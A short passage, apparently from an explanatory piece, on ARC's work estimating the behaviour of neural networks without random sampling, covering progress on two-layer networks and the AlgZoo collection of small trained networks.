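The method relies on the weights being random, because it ignores departures from a bell curve that training can make important. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, is meant as the next challenge. ARC says that matching random sampling on one of these networks, which has 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough.
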